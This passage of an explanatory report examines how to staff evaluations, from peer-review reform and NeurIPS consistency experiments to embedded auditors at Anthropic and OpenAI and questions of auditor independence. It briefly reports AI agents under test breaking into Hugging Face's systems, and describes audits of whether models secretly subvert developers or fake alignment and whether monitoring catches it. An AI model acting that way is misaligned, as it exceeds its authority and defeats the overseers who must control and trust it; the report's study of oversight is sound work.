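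Zhong proposes that reviewers earn points instead. In his example, a review earns one point, five points can be exchanged for exemption from an assigned review, and 100 for free registration at a conference. ICML has already promised a simpler reward, free registration for the top 25% of its 2026 reviewers, according to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues.

Zhong's case rests on argument and anecdotes, and the available comparisons give it only limited support. NeurIPS 2016 asked each paper's authors to name someone willing to review, and 36% of its reviewers were recruited this way. Stelmakh and colleagues report that these reviewers' scores did not differ significantly from those of invited reviewers, except that they were slightly harsher about clarity. At NeurIPS 2020, the quality of reviews by authors was only marginally lower. But in 2016 each paper's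 authors could still choose which of them reviewed, whereas ACL Rolling Review may now assign work to any qualified author. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about people who would have refused if they could.

*The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) reports a survey of 120 people who had reviewed at least one paper in the past year. Eighty called their load high or very high, and respondents wrote an estimated 25 to 32 reviews a year on average. When asked what most often kept them from writing better reviews, 110 named their workload and 64 named papers too far from their expertise.

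The survey cannot show how much quality suffers. Of the 120 respondents, 103 rated the quality of their own reviews as high or very high, but only 29 said the same of the reviews they received. Most were senior academics in Europe or North America, and people who care about reviewing or resent it may have been more likely to respond. The respondents' complaint about expertise is still a useful warning, because limiting a reviewer to five papers does not help much if two are on unfamiliar subjects.

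### Recruiting novices by their work

Stelmakh and colleagues tested a different way to enlarge the reviewer pool at ICML 2020. They invited master's and junior doctoral students at five leading American universities to try out as reviewers, and 200 signed up. The team gave 187 of them one paper each from a set of 19 whose reviews were not public, and 134 returned a review. The team removed the numerical scores, then judged the written comments together with the papers' authors. The team invited the 52 people whose reviews had impressed everyone who read them to join the pool, and all 52 accepted.

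This trial allows a comparison that is impossible when a project admits only people with credentials. About 13% of the 134 candidates met ICML's usual requirements for volunteers, which were two papers at leading venues and experience of reviewing for one. The published percentages imply that about 6 of these 17 candidates passed the trial (35%), compared with about 46 of the other 117 (39%). The requirements therefore did not predict who would write a good review. The numbers are small, though, and because all the candidates came from strong research groups, the result does not show that ICML could recruit from the general public.

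During the conference, the novices could ask a senior researcher questions and received examples, extra reminders and advice on common mistakes. Senior reviewers who did not know which reviewers were novices then rated reviews from 1 (below expectations) to 3 (above expectations).

| | Novices | Main pool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average quality of reviews | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Average length in characters | 4,759 | 2,858 |
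| Submitted at least one review by the first extended deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Average load | 3.0 papers | 5.4 papers |
| Assigned papers for which the reviewer had bid | 99% | 88% |
| Average fit with assigned papers | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The difference in quality is equivalent to moving 18 of every 100 reviews up one grade. It remained when the researchers compared the novices only with reviewers from the same five universities (2.11), and when they included only papers that had a novice reviewer.

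The last three rows of the table make it hard to say why the novices did better. They had fewer and better-matched papers, and they were also carefully selected and mentored. Stelmakh and colleagues wanted to test all of these together, so they do not treat the lighter load as a flaw in the comparison. But a conference that recruited thousands of novices to reduce its workload might not be able to give each of them only three well-matched papers.

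Enthusiasm may also explain part of the result. At NeurIPS 2020, people reviewing for a major conference for the first time wrote better reviews than experienced reviewers, so the novices' advantage might fade after a year or two. The senior reviewers may also have mistaken length for quality, since nobody had defined quality for them.

The programme took little work for what it produced. Selection took two to four days of one organiser's time and a few hours from the conference's chairs. Mentoring all 52 novices took about half as much work as one senior reviewer normally does overseeing some 20 papers.

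An AI evaluator could select generalists in the same way. It could ask candidates for written reasons in the trial batch and have specialists judge those reasons without seeing the candidates' résumés. The ICML trial required only one review per person, and its judges read 134 reviews to find 52 reviewers. At the same rate, finding 20 health raters would take about 52 completed trials.

### When two committees judge the same papers

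NeurIPS has twice sent some of its papers to two independent committees. In 2014, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. The conference had grown by 2021, but the result was almost the same for the 882 papers that were not withdrawn. Arbuzov and colleagues put the overlap between the two lists of accepted papers at 50% in 2014 and 49% in 2021.

The disagreement looks smaller as a share of all papers, because both committees rejected most of them. Bogner and Verdecchia note that the 2021 committees disagreed on only 23% of all papers. If each committee accepted the same number, about 11.5% of all papers were accepted by the first and rejected by the second, which is half of the roughly 23% that the first accepted.

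The committees therefore agreed on 77% of papers, but two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would have agreed on 65%. Kappa is

(0.77 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.34

The decisions were far from random, since committees choosing at random would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other accepted. But they were still too inconsistent for an author to conclude much from a single rejection.

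Individual reviews were noisier than the committees' decisions. In 2014, the two committees' average scores for 166 papers had a correlation of 0.55. Arbuzov and colleagues treat these as averages of three reviews, which implies that the variation among reviews of one paper is 2.45 times the variation in quality among papers. The reliability formula for comparing AI models then gives

G = 1 / (1 + 2.45 / n)

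A single review has a reliability of 0.29, and reaching 0.80 would take ten reviews per paper. That is more than three times the current number, so no conference could obtain that many for every paper.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, each committee chose between 25 and 29 of the shared papers for special presentation, and only three papers were on both lists. People evaluating AI models should expect similar disagreement when raters rank several strong models, even if the raters easily identify the weak ones.

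The experiments measured consistency, but two committees can agree and still be wrong. If all reviewers prefer polished papers from famous laboratories, the committees will agree more often without choosing better research.

An AI evaluator could easily copy this design by dividing the 20 health raters at random into two panels of ten and having both panels rate 100 of the prompts. If the panels prefer different chatbots, readers will learn more from that than from an agreement statistic for individual answers. If they prefer the same one, the evaluator still needs to check that the margin is larger than chance would produce.

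### Extra reviews for borderline papers

Since conferences cannot get ten reviews for every paper, some researchers propose giving more reviews only to papers near the acceptance threshold. An extra review is unlikely to change the decision on a very weak or very strong paper.

The Large Conference Matching method moves reviewers to borderline papers after the first reviews are in. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing those papers before anyone has read them, which avoids a second round. A language model compares pairs of papers, and a statistical model turns its choices into a ranking. Papers near the expected acceptance line get one extra human review, and decision-makers never see the ranking.

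Epstein and colleagues estimate the benefit, compared with giving the extra reviews to random papers, as

additional better decisions = (ρs − s²) × N × Δ

N is the number of papers, and s is the share that can get an extra review. ρ is the share of the language model's choices that turn out to be borderline, and Δ is how much more often one review changes the decision on a borderline paper than on one that isn't borderline.

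A conference with 30,000 papers and s = 0.3 has 9,000 extra reviews to assign. If it assigns them at random, about 2,700 go to borderline papers. In a test on 1,000 papers from ICLR 2025, 41% of the papers the language model chose for extra review were borderline. At that rate, 3,690 of the extra reviews would go to borderline papers, 990 more than with random assignment. Δ was 0.024, so those 990 reviews would improve about 24 decisions.

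The estimate is retrospective, and no conference tried the method. The 95% confidence interval for Δ runs from 0.003 to 0.045, so the benefit could be as small as 3 decisions or as large as 45. Epstein and colleagues estimated Δ by removing one review at a time and checking whether a statistical model would predict a different decision, but a different decision is not always a better one. Still, the language model's ranking cost only about $120 for the 1,000 papers, and the method requires no additional human reviews.

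Arbuzov and colleagues propose a much larger change, in which an AI system first returns about a fifth of papers as not ready for review. Researchers with other submissions then rank short summaries of the remaining papers in sets of ten, and each summary appears in 20 sets. The top 30% of submissions receive three full reviews, and the rest get no written review from a person.

In their simulation, this takes 3.4 hours of human work per submission instead of 6. It also accepts 95.5% of papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10% in quality, compared with 74% under the current system. These gains depend on the assumption that a quick ranking of a summary is as reliable as a full review, which nobody has measured. When the researchers made the rankings three times as noisy, the acceptance rate for these papers fell to 85.8%, which is still better than the current system's. But the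 simulation leaves out authors who exaggerate their results in the summary and reviewers who mark down competitors.

These proposals apply to AI evaluation only when it matters whether individual answers cross a threshold. If the health evaluator reports how many answers are harmful, a third opinion on split cases can change the result. If the evaluator compares the chatbots' average scores instead, rating more prompts is usually better than rating the doubtful answers again. Sending split items to a specialist works like Large Conference Matching, and it also misses cases where the first raters agree on the wrong answer.

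### Fixed terms on grant panels

Conferences assemble a new pool of reviewers every year, but research funders often keep the same panels for several rounds. The US National Institutes of Health generally appoints regular members of its standing panels for overlapping terms of several years, so only some of them leave at once. The European Research Council has generally alternated between two sets of panel members from year to year.

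Overlapping terms suit an AI evaluator better because they replace only a few raters at a time. If all 20 health raters start fixed terms of the same length together, they will also leave together. Alternating panels give members a rest and reduce any one group's influence, but consecutive rounds then have few raters in common. This matters less to a funding agency, which mainly ranks applications within one round, than to an evaluator who wants to know whether this year's chatbot is better than last year's.

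Fixed terms also let an evaluator remove someone without accusing them of poor work. But good raters have to leave too, so the evaluator may want to let them return after a break.

### Two differences from AI evaluation

Conferences can demand unpaid reviewing because reviewers want to publish in them. An author who ignores a reviewing duty at ICLR, for example, may lose the chance to publish a paper there. A clinician who rates chatbot answers has usually submitted nothing and can leave, so the evaluator has to offer fair pay and a reasonable workload.

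AI companies submit models for evaluation, and an evaluator could ask each company to supply raters in return. This would create a much stronger conflict of interest than peer review has. An author who unfairly marks down one of 30,000 competing papers barely improves their own paper's chances. In a study of only two chatbots, a rater from one company can directly help its chatbot by marking down the other company's. Conferences can reduce the problem by having authors judge only papers outside their own group, but this doesn't work with only two competitors. It would be safer for the companies to pay into a common fund that the evaluator uses to hire independent raters.

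The second difference is that a paper stays the same while reviewers read it. For ICLR 2027, authors could not change their papers between the deadline on September 16 and the release of reviews on October 29. They may then revise until November 11, but reviewers can ignore large changes. ICLR will announce decisions on December 9, 12 weeks after the deadline, and they will still apply to the papers the authors submitted.

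A company may update a chatbot during those 12 weeks. The health evaluator can keep updates from affecting the ratings by collecting all 1,200 answers before the first rater starts. It can also record the collection date and the exact version of each model. The ratings will still describe the chatbots as they were on that date, and patients may be using different versions by the time the evaluator publishes the results.

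## Choosing and staffing auditors of AI companies

Anyone who needs an auditor for an AI company has far less choice than the health evaluator, who can recruit 20 raters, average their scores and replace those who leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations, and some of them, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, specialise in one kind of risk.

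Auditors' judgments are also hard to combine. If one auditor concludes that a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model and another concludes that it would not, the average of the two conclusions means nothing. A second auditor is still useful for finding what the first one missed. Suppose that an auditor finds 70% of the serious weaknesses in whatever it examines. Three auditors who each examine the whole company will together find 1 − 0.3³ = 97% of them, if they miss things independently. If they divide the company into three parts instead, only one auditor looks at each weakness, and they find 70%. (As with raters, shared mistakes reduce this benefit.)

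An auditor may see unreleased models and training methods, which are more sensitive than the two chatbot answers a health rater sees. Competitors would pay a great deal to learn about these models and methods, so AI companies want a say in who audits them and what the auditors publish.

An AI company usually chooses its own auditor and has an interest in the result. Suppose five auditors are equally skilled but differ in severity, and the company knows roughly how severe each one is. If severity follows a normal distribution, the most lenient of the five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations more lenient than a typical auditor. By choosing that auditor, the company can get a favourable report without putting pressure on anyone.

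### How outsiders worked before the autumn of 2026

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a model only briefly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer ran its own tests from those that apply independent methods. Applying independent methods takes more time and access, and evaluators often had little of either. NPR reported that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model before its release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

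Companies could also control auditors' reports. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR did disclose this at the top of the post.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, and Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

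### Anthropic's evaluators

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised ongoing, "employee-like" access for a team of embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will red-team models, assess their alignment (whether they follow human intentions) and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, but thinks that in the long term the money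 should come from "pooled or government sources" (quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

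METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the middle level see less but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms it has not worked with before, while they establish a working relationship. A newcomer, which has little reputation for readers to judge it by, therefore also has the least freedom to publish.

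The first major report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, not just the limited categories it had described in October. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

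METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right and, where it could, described the missing evidence in a table. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who cannot see it have to rely on METR's. The choice of auditor therefore matters more when less of the evidence is published.

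### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The table summarises the first phase as described in the newsletter thezvi, which quotes OpenAI and Apollo at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data and records; monitoring systems; some researchers | Two reports, with possible redactions |
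| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) | Versions of the model saved during that run, with training, test and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results; safety documents; some researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
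| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, for monitoring and debugging during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, a total of roughly 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's first assessment will last only six weeks, but Transluce and OpenAI intend to do another of about eight weeks in early 2027.

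Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues ignored a warning about a model, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

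This is better than giving the company a veto, but it makes interviews less useful for learning facts that nobody wrote down. OpenAI can also describe an unwelcome fact as confidential. Reuters notes that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a laboratory considers valuable intellectual property, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a redaction protects trade secrets or hides unwelcome facts.

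The four assessors have mostly different tasks, so if one of them misses a weakness, the others will probably not examine it. According to thezvi, none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was among the first tasks in Amodei's proposal.

### Is this employee-like access?

Several AI safety researchers argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious concern may therefore keep quiet.

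OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety employees. One, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and he now calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly. All three have reason to be critical of OpenAI, but they know more than most outsiders about how it treats auditors.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Approval may be a reasonable security measure, but it also lets OpenAI exclude the people it expects to be most critical.

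OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

The critics are right that the reply does not show that the assessors have the same access as an employee. But the assessors do not need that access for every question. To check whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo mainly needs the training data and the saved versions of the model. To check whether models attempted subversion during internal use, it would benefit greatly from access to Slack, where an engineer might mention strange behaviour that the monitoring system did not record. OpenAI also acknowledged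 in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed, so a clean result would be evidence about one training run and not about the company.

### Skill and independence

Anthropic states two criteria for evaluators, which are hard to meet together. Evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models, including knowledge of how tests can fail, such as when a model pretends to share its developers' aims. They also need independence, so they should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

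METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and its staff also includes former Anthropic employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Such careers show familiarity with the work but, like raters' credentials, do not show good judgment. A better test would be to have candidates look for the causes of a past incident in its records, when investigators already know those causes. Someone other than the audited company should choose the incident, because the company could choose an easy one.

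On September 18, more than 100 AI researchers published minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, and the number of signatories later passed 200. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use its Claude models. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

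Other work for the same client can give an audit firm a financial reason to avoid criticism, even when nobody pays for a good result. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm earns $10 million from an audit and $200 million from other work for the client. If a critical report makes the client five percentage points less likely to renew the other work, the firm's expected loss is $10 million, as much as the whole audit fee. The individual auditors may never think about the other contract, but their managers might.

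METR has no such contract. It says that it takes no money from AI companies or their employees, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. But it depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models and for free use of other models, and it acknowledges that this encourages a cordial relationship. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of their employees.

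*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

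METR and Redwood themselves provide the strongest evidence that access can influence an auditor. They told Reuters that nothing important to their conclusions about the Hugging Face incident was removed, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information. But they also said that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but an unpaid auditor that wants to be invited back still has some of the same incentives as a paid one.

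Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in January 2026. It sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). If AI developers became important customers, Apollo would have the same kind of conflict as Accenture. Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire refused.

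Excluding everyone with any tie to an AI company would leave few people who could audit it. A more practical rule depends on the task. A contractor with commercial ties can help a company debug its models, because the company has good reason to want an honest answer. When the public relies on the conclusion, an auditor's other business with the company is a good reason to choose someone else, because business ties are easier to avoid than old friendships in a small field.

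### Working at two laboratories

AI companies also worry that assessors will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that they have discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams, and preventing evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Having employees observe could discourage staff from speaking frankly. Restricting evaluators to one laboratory at a time caps their load, like a conference's limit on papers per reviewer, so there must be at least as many evaluating organisations as places for them at the laboratories.

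Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits. If each of the six wanted four assessors, the number OpenAI has, there would be 24 places to fill.

| Laboratories per organisation at once | Organisations needed |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 |

The world has a few dozen evaluation organisations, some of them specialised, so limiting each one to a single laboratory could require using most of them. The limit would also force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Accenture would have to change its plans too. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

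The limit has a much smaller effect if it applies to individuals. Filling all 24 places with teams of six would take 144 people, and someone who works full-time at one laboratory can't work full-time at another anyway. An organisation could then send separate teams to two laboratories and forbid them to discuss confidential details with each other.

A waiting period would require many more people. Someone who worked for four months and then had to stay away from other laboratories for twelve would be available only a quarter of the time, unless they returned to the same laboratory. Keeping all 144 places filled with different people would therefore take 576 people.

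Banning organisations from auditing more than one company would also make audits less informative. When the same auditor examines two companies, its severity largely cancels out in the comparison, as a rater's does across two chatbots. If METR examined only Anthropic and Apollo only OpenAI, readers could not tell whether the less favourable report was due to a worse company or a harsher auditor. An organisation with one client also loses all its access if that client ends the relationship, so a rule that protects secrets can make auditors less independent. Applying the limit to individual auditors instead of organisations avoids most of this harm, although the company must trust that the teams stay separate.

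### The supply of auditors

Money is probably not the main obstacle to training more auditors, given METR's $71 million and the billions that Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest, but finding people with the right experience takes time. METR had only 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Apollo had three people in its San Francisco office in May 2026 and hoped to have more than ten by the end of the year. A six-person team at OpenAI is therefore a large commitment for that office unless colleagues come from London.

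Six people may also be too few for the task. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and will leave some things unreviewed. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established procedure. Krell works for a security company, not an evaluator, but his description matches what happened in the Hugging Face investigation.

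The size of the team should depend on the question. Six people may be enough to examine one training run closely, but probably not to confirm that a large company keeps all its safety commitments. An auditor with too few staff to examine every record can choose records at random and report what share it examined. If 1% of 10,000 incident records conceal a serious problem, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The auditor can't calculate these chances if the company chooses the records.

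### What laws and standards require

Legislators can regulate auditors' qualifications, their independence or who appoints them. Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let the public report misconduct. Enrolment makes auditors easier to identify but does not show that they are competent. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. A certificate could therefore be worth a lot of money, and developers would have more reason to seek the most lenient certifier unless the state supervised the certifiers closely.

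Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it may demand access to the model, including its source code. The experts must have current technical expertise and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the one whose model is being evaluated. Because the Commission appoints the experts, a company can't select a lenient one, but if the Commission interpreted independence strictly, it could exclude many of the people who know the technology best.

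The Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators routinely. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models does commit signatories to using qualified, independent evaluators, with some exceptions. One covers companies that searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator, so a shortage of auditors can weaken the commitment.

The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for auditors of very large online platforms and search engines, which must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must have proven technical competence and expertise in risk management, and its fee may not depend on the result. It must not have provided the company with other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. Under a similar rule for AI, Accenture's eligibility would depend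 on whether helping businesses adopt Claude counts as related to Claude's safety. The company still chooses its own auditor, so some conflict of interest remains.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, covers organisations that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for developing or using AI responsibly. It supplements the general rules for certification bodies with requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI and for working out how long an audit should take. An auditor who meets these requirements should be able to check whether a company follows a documented procedure for testing its models. This is useful for the gap that thezvi identified at OpenAI, but meeting the requirements does not qualify anyone to find hidden misbehaviour in a training run.

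Certifiers of management systems usually base audit time on the number of staff and adjust it for complexity and risk. Staff numbers are a poor guide to how long an embedded assessment will take, because a small team of engineers can run AI agents that produce more records than the auditors could read. The auditor should estimate the time from the number of records and the share it needs to examine, and agree on the estimate before the work begins.

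### Rotating auditors

An auditor who stays at a company for years knows where to look for problems, but may also come to accept some of them as normal. To address this, the Digital Services Act limits auditors to ten consecutive years with the same company. European listed companies generally have to change their financial audit firm after ten years too, although countries may allow longer if the company invites competing bids. American rules let a company keep the same audit firm but require a new lead partner, the person in charge of the audit, after five years.

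Research on financial audits gives some support to both sides. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied audits in Italy, where listed companies had to change audit firms every nine years. New firms spent more hours on their first audit but charged less for it, and audit quality was lower in the first three years than later. This suggests that an auditor's accumulated knowledge of a company is valuable. But the researchers had to infer audit quality largely from the companies' accounts, which depend on the company as well as the auditor.

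Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied a smaller change in China, where the partner in charge had to leave but the firm could stay. Auditors required more corrections to companies' accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner's fresh view may explain the first-year increase. The last-year increase probably occurs because partners are more careful when they know that a successor will soon examine their work.

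These studies support changing the people before changing the organisation, though AI audits may differ from financial ones. A ten-year limit would also have little effect in such a young field. METR, which Barnes founded in 2022, would not reach the limit until 2032 even if it had audited the same company since its first day.

Very short terms waste scarce expertise. If assessors need a month to learn a company's systems, they lose a quarter of a four-month engagement but only 4% of a two-year one. Transluce would have about two weeks left of its six-week engagement. OpenAI could reduce this loss by inviting the same people back for the follow-on assessment in 2027.

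A team of six could instead replace two members a year, much as a rater panel replaces a few members at a time. Nobody would stay for more than three years, and four of the six would always have at least a year's experience of the company. The newcomers should re-examine some of their predecessors' evidence and reach their own conclusion before reading the earlier one. This would be particularly useful after a report like METR's in November, because a successor with the same access could check the evidence redacted from the public version.

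## Staffing evaluations when models change quickly

A panel that takes two months to recruit and use may finish judging a model after a better one has replaced it. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of what language models can do. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models in succession led this index, for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had led for 352 days, but no later model has led for as long as 100 days.

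Suppose the health evaluator starts recruiting the day a leading chatbot comes out, takes four weeks to assemble a panel and then needs three weeks (15 working days) for the ratings. About half the time, the chatbot will have lost its lead before the evaluator has a result.

Not every change of leader calls for a new study. Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if it beats the old one's score by any amount, even within the margin of error. When GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 in October 2025, it scored 150.5 against 150.0, with a confidence interval from about 147 to 157. Many patients also keep using older chatbots, so results about a former leader can still be useful. But a small rise on a general index can accompany a large change in one subject, such as medical advice, so the evaluator can't rely on the index alone to decide which releases to skip.

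### Five days instead of 15

If the evaluator has only five working days, each health rater can do 90 ratings, working three hours a day at six ratings an hour. The 10% cap of 240 ratings then no longer limits anyone.

| Working days | Most ratings per rater | Minimum number of raters |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 240 | 10 |
| 5 | 90 | 27 |
| 4 | 72 | 34 |

The planned panel of 20 could complete only 1,800 of the 2,400 ratings. The evaluator could train seven more people for $840, or ask everyone to work four hours a day. It could also cut the number of prompts from 600 to 450. Under the assumptions used earlier, this would raise the standard error of the difference between the chatbots only from 0.102 to 0.106 points, because most of it comes from the raters' differing preferences.

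The cut does more harm when the evaluator is looking for rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 300, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers rises from 13% with 600 prompts to 22% with 450.

A short study also leaves little time to make up for absences. A rater who is ill for two days can catch up during a 15-day study. In five days, 27 raters can do 2,430 ratings, only 30 more than needed, so the study would be left unfinished if the raters missed two days in total between them.

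### How long outsiders get

SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model, the same time as in the table's four-day row. A new panel of 34 clinicians could hardly be ready that quickly unless someone had recruited and trained them beforehand.

Reed and colleagues note that developers sometimes test models under significant time constraints. The STREAM standard asks developers to state how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. Time for interpretation matters as much as time for testing, since a panel that reports the evening before a release is unlikely to delay it.

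Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testing starts too late if it begins with the final version of a model shortly before release, as it often did until recently. By then, the company may already have used the model internally for months, and some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo adds that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught it. Apollo works as an embedded assessor and so benefits from this argument, but its point about timing is sound, because hiring more raters cannot prevent harm that occurred before they saw the model.

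Embedded assessments give assessors more time, although models can still change during them. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are more than twice the median lead on Epoch AI's index. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Since a quarter is nearly as long as two median leads, some models could be released and superseded between reports. GovAI therefore also recommends clear ways for assessors to escalate urgent findings.

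### How human results age

Studies of what people can do with AI age especially quickly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

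| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

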